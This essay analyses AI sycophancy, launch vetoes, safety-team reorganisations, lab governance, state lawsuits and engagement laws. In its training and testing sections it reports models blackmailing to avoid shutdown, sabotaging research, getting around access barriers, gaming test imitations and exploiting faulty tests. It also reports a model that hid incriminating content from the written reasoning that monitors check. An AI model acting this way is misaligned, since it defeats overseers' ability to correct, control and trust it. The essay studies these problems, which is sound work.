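The veto more than halves the share of launches that are faulty, but 60% of the testers' objections are false alarms. A manager reviewing the blocked launches would find that most of the models were good and the delays unnecessary.

Delay does more harm to a developer that is racing competitors. A safety research team can use several per cent of a company's computing power without holding up a release, but a veto blocks the release for everyone who worked on the model. Generous spending on safety research is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a veto.

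In 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had warned against flying in the cold and their managers had overruled them. Like HH's testers, the engineers had a serious worry and too little data to prove it. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. They based this recommendation on one organisation's failures, so it doesn't show how often such an authority prevents an accident.

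### OpenAI's promises and later launches

In its second account of the April update, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight and explain the known limitations of each update. But it did not say who could block a launch or how much sycophancy would be enough to block one.

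GPT-5, released that August, provides the best evidence that OpenAI acted on these promises. OpenAI published the model's sycophancy scores on fixed test messages, along with results from real conversations. In early A/B tests, it found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The results from real conversations are useful because a model trained against a sycophancy score can learn to satisfy the grader on familiar kinds of message. But if a similar grader judged the real conversations, it may have missed the same kinds of sycophancy.

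In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again and added a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards.

Sycophancy results are harder to find for later models. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but not sycophancy. The card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no section on sycophancy in its table of contents. OpenAI may still run the tests privately, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether it ran them before those launches.

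The August launch also tested the promise to be sceptical of good A/B results. OpenAI had run long simulated conversations with difficult users and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policies:

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 0.988 |
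| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.911 | 0.965 |

In the self-harm conversations, the share of messages that broke the policies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that this increase was statistically significant but launched Sol anyway. It explained that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online tests, and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In May, OpenAI had given much the same explanation for a decline in emotional reliance scores that was not statistically significant.

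This resembles the decision to launch HH, since good online results again outweighed a warning. But in August OpenAI had checked the online results for harmful replies as well as for whether users liked the model. The simulated conversations were deliberately extreme, and Sol still did better on self-harm than any pre-June version in the table. Sol also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult questions, so holding it back would have had a downside for users. OpenAI also disclosed the decline, as it had promised to do with known limitations.

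Online tests can easily miss rare harms, which weakens OpenAI's explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model gives one dangerous reply in every 100,000 conversations and the new one gives three. If OpenAI reviews 100,000 conversations with the new model, there is about a 20% chance that it will find at most one dangerous reply and see no increase. The card doesn't give the size of the online tests or the rates they found, so readers can't judge how reassuring the results were.

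### A different measure of success

Reviewers would have a stronger case against a flattering model if the company had a good measure of whether the model helped people. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the launch promises, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a good sign. It also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

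OpenAI did not explain how it would measure this, and it still tracked return visits. People in a launch meeting are likely to give more weight to a goal that has a number than to one that doesn't yet. The "Code Orange" two months later included a target for daily users.

### Moving reviewers closer to training

OpenAI also reorganized the reviewers who had raised the alarm about HH. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025) describes an August 2025 memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, moved their Model Behavior team into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after pretraining. The team's roughly 14 researchers would now report to the head of Post Training, Max Schwarzer. Their founding leader, Joanne Jang, left the team to start a group working on new ways for people to use AI.

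The move could have increased the team's influence. People who work beside the engineers choosing the rewards can object before training begins, which is much easier than blocking a finished model. But the team now reported to the person responsible for producing better models, who might be reluctant to reject one. The team probably had no veto before the move, because it had been unable to stop HH.

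In July 2026, Chen similarly placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that he wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics responded that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. In the same memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, according to WIRED. That could leave less time for hands-on testing, which had provided the only warning about HH before launch.

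Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other recent departures, including the head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The list doesn't show that any of them left over a launch decision. But a formal right to refuse a launch is of little use without experienced people to exercise it. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

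Some of OpenAI's disbanded teams are less relevant here because their job was not to check whether a model was ready to launch. The seven-person mission alignment team, for example, existed to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, matters more. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for each type of risk report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that neither side disputes that the work was divided among senior staff. The article raises the concern that no single team now has a complete picture of the risks. It also argues for the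 change on the grounds that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work with the engineers can respond to them.

OpenAI could still hold back a model after the reported change. In early August, it slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level OpenAI calls critical. The model was apparently GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September with stronger safeguards. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow development, so it is unclear whether the safety staff could have done so alone.

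### Written principles and commercial pressure

A reviewer who objects to a model can appeal to the company's behaviour specification. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution that Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that is not in their interest. These standards apply even if flattery makes users more likely to return.

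Developers also use the documents in training. OpenAI taught Astra the Model Spec by having it work through many examples of how the principles apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has trained models on documents about its constitution. But a principle has little effect on a launch if nobody tests for it. The staff who did HH's vibe checks knew the Model Spec well, but this did not stop the launch. OpenAI later wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that the goals needed to be backed by strong tests.

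Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that competition and commercial pressure affect how it makes the model. This is unusually frank for a document meant to guide a model, but it does not relieve the pressure, and Anthropic can rewrite the constitution if it becomes inconvenient.

Some critics expect developers to set aside principles like these whenever they conflict with a profitable launch. They think developers keep the safety projects that are cheap or good for publicity and drop the rest. One of their examples is Superalignment, an OpenAI team that studied how to control future systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. According to The Next Web, one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

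This view is hard to disprove because almost any safety measure can look easy or good for publicity in hindsight. A better test is whether a developer has ever delayed something valuable. OpenAI did so when it slowed its model in August 2026, and Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands and doing some good things that required substantial sacrifice, but still considers its safety culture inadequate.

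Neither delay was about sycophancy. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking ability, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier. A model that is slightly too agreeable crosses no such threshold and may please customers. The critics' prediction is more plausible for faults like this, and a developer could test it by setting a limit for sycophancy before anyone knows how the next model scores.

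### When training fixes only the test

If reviewers refuse to launch a model that flatters users, engineers still have to fix it. Training may remove the flattery only in the situations the reviewers test.

Anthropic studied this problem with a different kind of misbehaviour. In fictional scenarios, some of its older models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar situations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

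The researchers got the same improvement from a set of conversations about 28 times smaller, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, because Claude was not the one facing temptation. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on close imitations of the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

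Training a model on imitations of a test can also mislead whoever approves its launch. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of a blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test itself. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such imitations. The two models differ in other ways, so the imitations may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who relied on the blackmail score would have thought Sonnet 4.5 was better behaved than it was.

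Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which some kinds of training carried over to new situations and others mostly did not. Those results involved older models and dramatic misconduct, so they don't show whether teaching a model the reasons for honesty would also make it flatter people less.

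Poor generalisation is a reason to separate the people who write launch tests from those who train the model, even if the test writers have no veto. Engineers can't train a model on a test that nobody has written yet. OpenAI built several of its tests for Astra after training had finished. In one, the model was supposed to respect a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%, which suggests that some of Astra's training carried over to new situations. OpenAI cautions that good results on such tests do not show that a model will respect every restriction.

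OpenAI also began requiring new alignment tests before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, so reviewers can now stop a model before the launch stage. But they can act only on problems they detect, and some of their evidence comes from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

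## Ownership, lawsuits and regulation as ways to change the incentives

A developer's internal reviewers can block a model that flatters users only while the company's leaders let them. Some critics expect leaders to drop any internal rule that hurts the business too much, unless something changes the pressures on those leaders. Courts, legislatures and owners who want more than profit might change those pressures.

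### What OpenAI's foundation can do

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns at 100 times their investment, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in the Florida Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI. In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove both the caps and the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) reported that OpenAI kept the oversight after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. OpenAI removed the caps when it completed the restructuring in October 2025.

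The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit written into its charter. Courts generally defer to directors on that balance, as the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg note in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). The legal form alone therefore constrains a company very little.

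The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more specific powers under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute.

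The committee would have the authority to stop a model like HH, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, only if flattery counts as a matter of "safety and security". A model that praises someone for stopping their medication surely raises a safety issue, but one that overpraises business plans may not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. On other matters, the directors may weigh profit as usual.

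### How Anthropic's trust differs

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board and influences the company through those directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers. Eldar and Ørberg think this provision is meant for extreme circumstances, not for directing ordinary business.

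They see a bigger difference in what each overseer gains from growth. The trust exists to govern Anthropic, not to collect its profits. OpenAI's foundation owns a stake worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, and plans to spend its income on causes such as curing diseases. If delaying a model lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation's stake would lose about $2 billion in value. Its directors could sincerely believe that launching a slightly flattering model would do more good than holding it back.

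### The case for these structures

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace any who sacrifice growth for caution. Investors can't easily do that at OpenAI or Anthropic, so directors there risk less by being cautious. OpenAI makes a broader claim in *Built to benefit everyone*, that its structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". But a structure matters most when the two conflict, as they do when a model's flattery brings users back.

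There is some evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

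The coalition also doubts that the committee can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff, although the restructuring agreement entitles the foundation to the help it reasonably needs. In September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement required a second independent director by late October. Paul Christiano has since joined the foundation's board, which would meet the requirement if he does not join the company's board.

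### Why critics expect investors to win

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, Weiss argues that such structures are greatly overrated. Outsiders charged with protecting the public often lack the tools or influence to restrain insiders who want profit. Profit caps are also easy to get around, particularly for investors who have strategic motives or can benefit indirectly.

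Under OpenAI's old cap on returns, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion, so the cap gave no reason for restraint until returns became enormous. The cap also would not count any profit the investor made by selling OpenAI computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon after OpenAI introduced the cap, and became a preferred partner as part of the deal.

Weiss adds that an unusual structure may drive away the money and talent that safe development needs, while ordinary corporations can already provide many of the same benefits. He advises policymakers to examine who actually holds power before they defend a structure, which is good advice. However, OpenAI's restructuring is partly a counterexample to his claim about outsiders, because two attorneys general with legal authority over charities made the company keep an oversight arrangement it had proposed to end.

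A more sweeping argument is that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier of AI. Training the best models costs so much that developers depend on investors and on the companies that supply computing power. They will not spend billions on a model that a developer might withhold for the public good. If one developer becomes too cautious, they can fund another, and researchers will go where the computing power is. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff and most employees threatened to leave. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its profit cap.

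These examples show that investors can defeat a board in a fight over who runs the company or who receives its profits. They are weaker evidence about the many smaller choices that shape a model. A developer can accept its investors' terms and still give user ratings less weight, because few investors would notice. The pursuit of profit can also lead to better behaviour, since businesses will pay for a model they can trust.

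Competition appears to leave developers some choice, since their models can behave differently under the same commercial incentive. In Wu and colleagues' sponsorship tests, GPT-5.1 usually suggested a payday lender to a user in financial trouble, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Anthropic also remained a frontier developer after a costly dispute with the Pentagon over its safety commitments. Eldar and Ørberg think Anthropic's corporate structure made compromise harder, though its executives' own views might have led to the same result.

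### Whether ownership has changed a model

No public document traces a change in a model's behaviour to either structure. Kolter's testimony comes closest, but it concerns when OpenAI released models, not how they behaved. The committee might have asked for a fix to a behavioural fault, or only for more time to assess a model's hacking abilities.

The order of events is also a reason not to give the structures much credit. OpenAI released HH six months before the restructuring, when the nonprofit still controlled the business, investors' returns were still capped and the safety committee already existed. That stricter arrangement didn't prevent the update. Anthropic developed its test for sycophancy in 2022, before it set up the trust, so the trust can't explain that decision. The same people may have wanted both the test and the trust.

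To show that the committee had changed a model's behaviour, outsiders would need records of it asking OpenAI to fix a particular fault, and test results for the model before and after. OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the committee used its powers.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

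Lawsuits could change a company's incentives, whoever owns it, by making harm expensive. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking "by any means, regardless of truth", because longer use produces training data, leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions and raises the company's market value. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI built sycophancy into ChatGPT as a feature for this purpose.

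The complaint's evidence for that intention is weak. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Without knowing what people asked, nobody can tell how many of the "yes" answers should have been "no". The complaint also describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher, Steven Adler, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. This is good evidence of how the model behaved with one user, but OpenAI could have produced the same behaviour by accident, as it says it did with HH.

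On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. In November, Oregon announced its own action for $2.035 billion, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

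Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so to learn, find information, build skills or get things done, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. But an average can hide heavy use. If 5% of teenagers spent two hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be below 15 minutes.

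No court has found any of these allegations to be true. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but that ruling decided only which court should hear the case.

### What a lawsuit could change

A state could win one of these cases without proving anything about how OpenAI trains its models, because the main charge concerns what the company told the public. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict its use of children's data, among other remedies listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could obey an order about its marketing without changing the rewards it uses in training. Florida asked for more in September, when it sought a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models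 without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

Product liability law is better suited to challenging how a company builds a model, because a plaintiff can argue that the design is defective. In three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the first argument, plaintiffs will find it harder to challenge a model's design.

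Whether lawsuits deter a company depends on the size of the risk as well as the legal theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more flattering model would earn a company an extra $600 million, and that one state has a 10% chance of winning $2 billion in a lawsuit over it. The expected cost is $200 million, so the company would still expect to profit from launching the model. If ten states each have a 10% chance of winning $2 billion, the expected cost rises to $2 billion, and the company would expect to lose money.

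This deterrent works best for harms that a plaintiff can prove. The states' complaints focus on suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. A model that makes millions of people slightly too sure of themselves may do a lot of harm in total, but hardly any of them could prove in court that it had harmed them. Lawsuits may therefore make developers more careful about how their models respond to people in crisis but do little to reduce everyday flattery.

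The timing of OpenAI's changes suggests that lawsuits have had some effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. It retired GPT-4o as similar suits accumulated. But OpenAI was already working on sycophancy and distress before Raine's parents sued, and parental controls restrict a product without changing the model.

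Lawsuits and investigations can also uncover evidence, as New Mexico's case against Meta did. States led by New York and California subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026 and are examining whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Those records could show whether anyone linked a usage target to a training decision, even if no case reaches a verdict.

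### Laws about engagement

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Unlike their letter, the measures in the table can compel companies to act, though most cover companion chatbots, which are built to meet people's social or emotional needs.

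| Measure | Main requirements | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry (September 2025) | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, must explain how they make money from engagement and test companion chatbots for harm | Information only |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Disclosure and product features |
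| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users might be misled; follow a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Disclosure and product features |
| Washington State's HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Take reasonable measures against manipulative ways of holding minors' attention, including excessive praise | The chatbot's behaviour |
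| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force since February 2025) | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Any AI system's behaviour |

None of these measures specifies which rewards a developer must use in training. The Federal Trade Commission's orders address the link between revenue and model behaviour most directly, because they require companies to explain it, but they do not require any company to change its models.

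SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But a teenager who uses a chatbot for 15 minutes a day will rarely see the law's break reminder, and the reminder does not affect what the chatbot says during the three hours before it appears. An earlier draft would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill. It would have been hard to apply, since making a chatbot more useful also encourages more use.

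Washington's law deals more directly with flattery. It lets the company choose the method, which could be changing the training rewards, rewriting the system prompt or filtering replies. This is sensible because legislators don't know which method works best. But the law protects only minors, so the easiest way to comply may be to give their accounts a separate system prompt, which wouldn't change how the model behaves for everyone else.

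### When the outside measure becomes the target

A company can satisfy an outside rule without achieving the rule's purpose, just as it can with its own targets. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to comply with this law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, but under the new one OpenAI merely "may solicit and obtain input".

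If that reading is right, a law meant to make promises binding gave OpenAI a reason to promise less. The older framework remains in effect, and OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August as the model approached one of the framework's thresholds. But only the weaker document exposes the company to penalties. Both documents concern severe risks, not sycophancy, but a law that held developers to their own standards on sycophancy could have the same result.

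A dispute in late 2026 raised the problem for the whole industry. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

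perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for a three-word text, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had split its probability evenly among four words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

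The last objection is that a developer could make its model more capable while staying within a perplexity limit. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly, but reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer without improving its prediction of ordinary text. If the limit were a perplexity of 5, a developer could stop pretraining at 5.1 and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning. More of the model's training would then be of the kind in which coding models learned to exploit faulty tests.

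Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but his objection doesn't depend on that. A limit that combined several measures would be harder to game, especially if some were tests that developers couldn't see in advance. If the limit applied to the whole industry, someone outside the companies would have to write those tests and have enough access to the models to run them.
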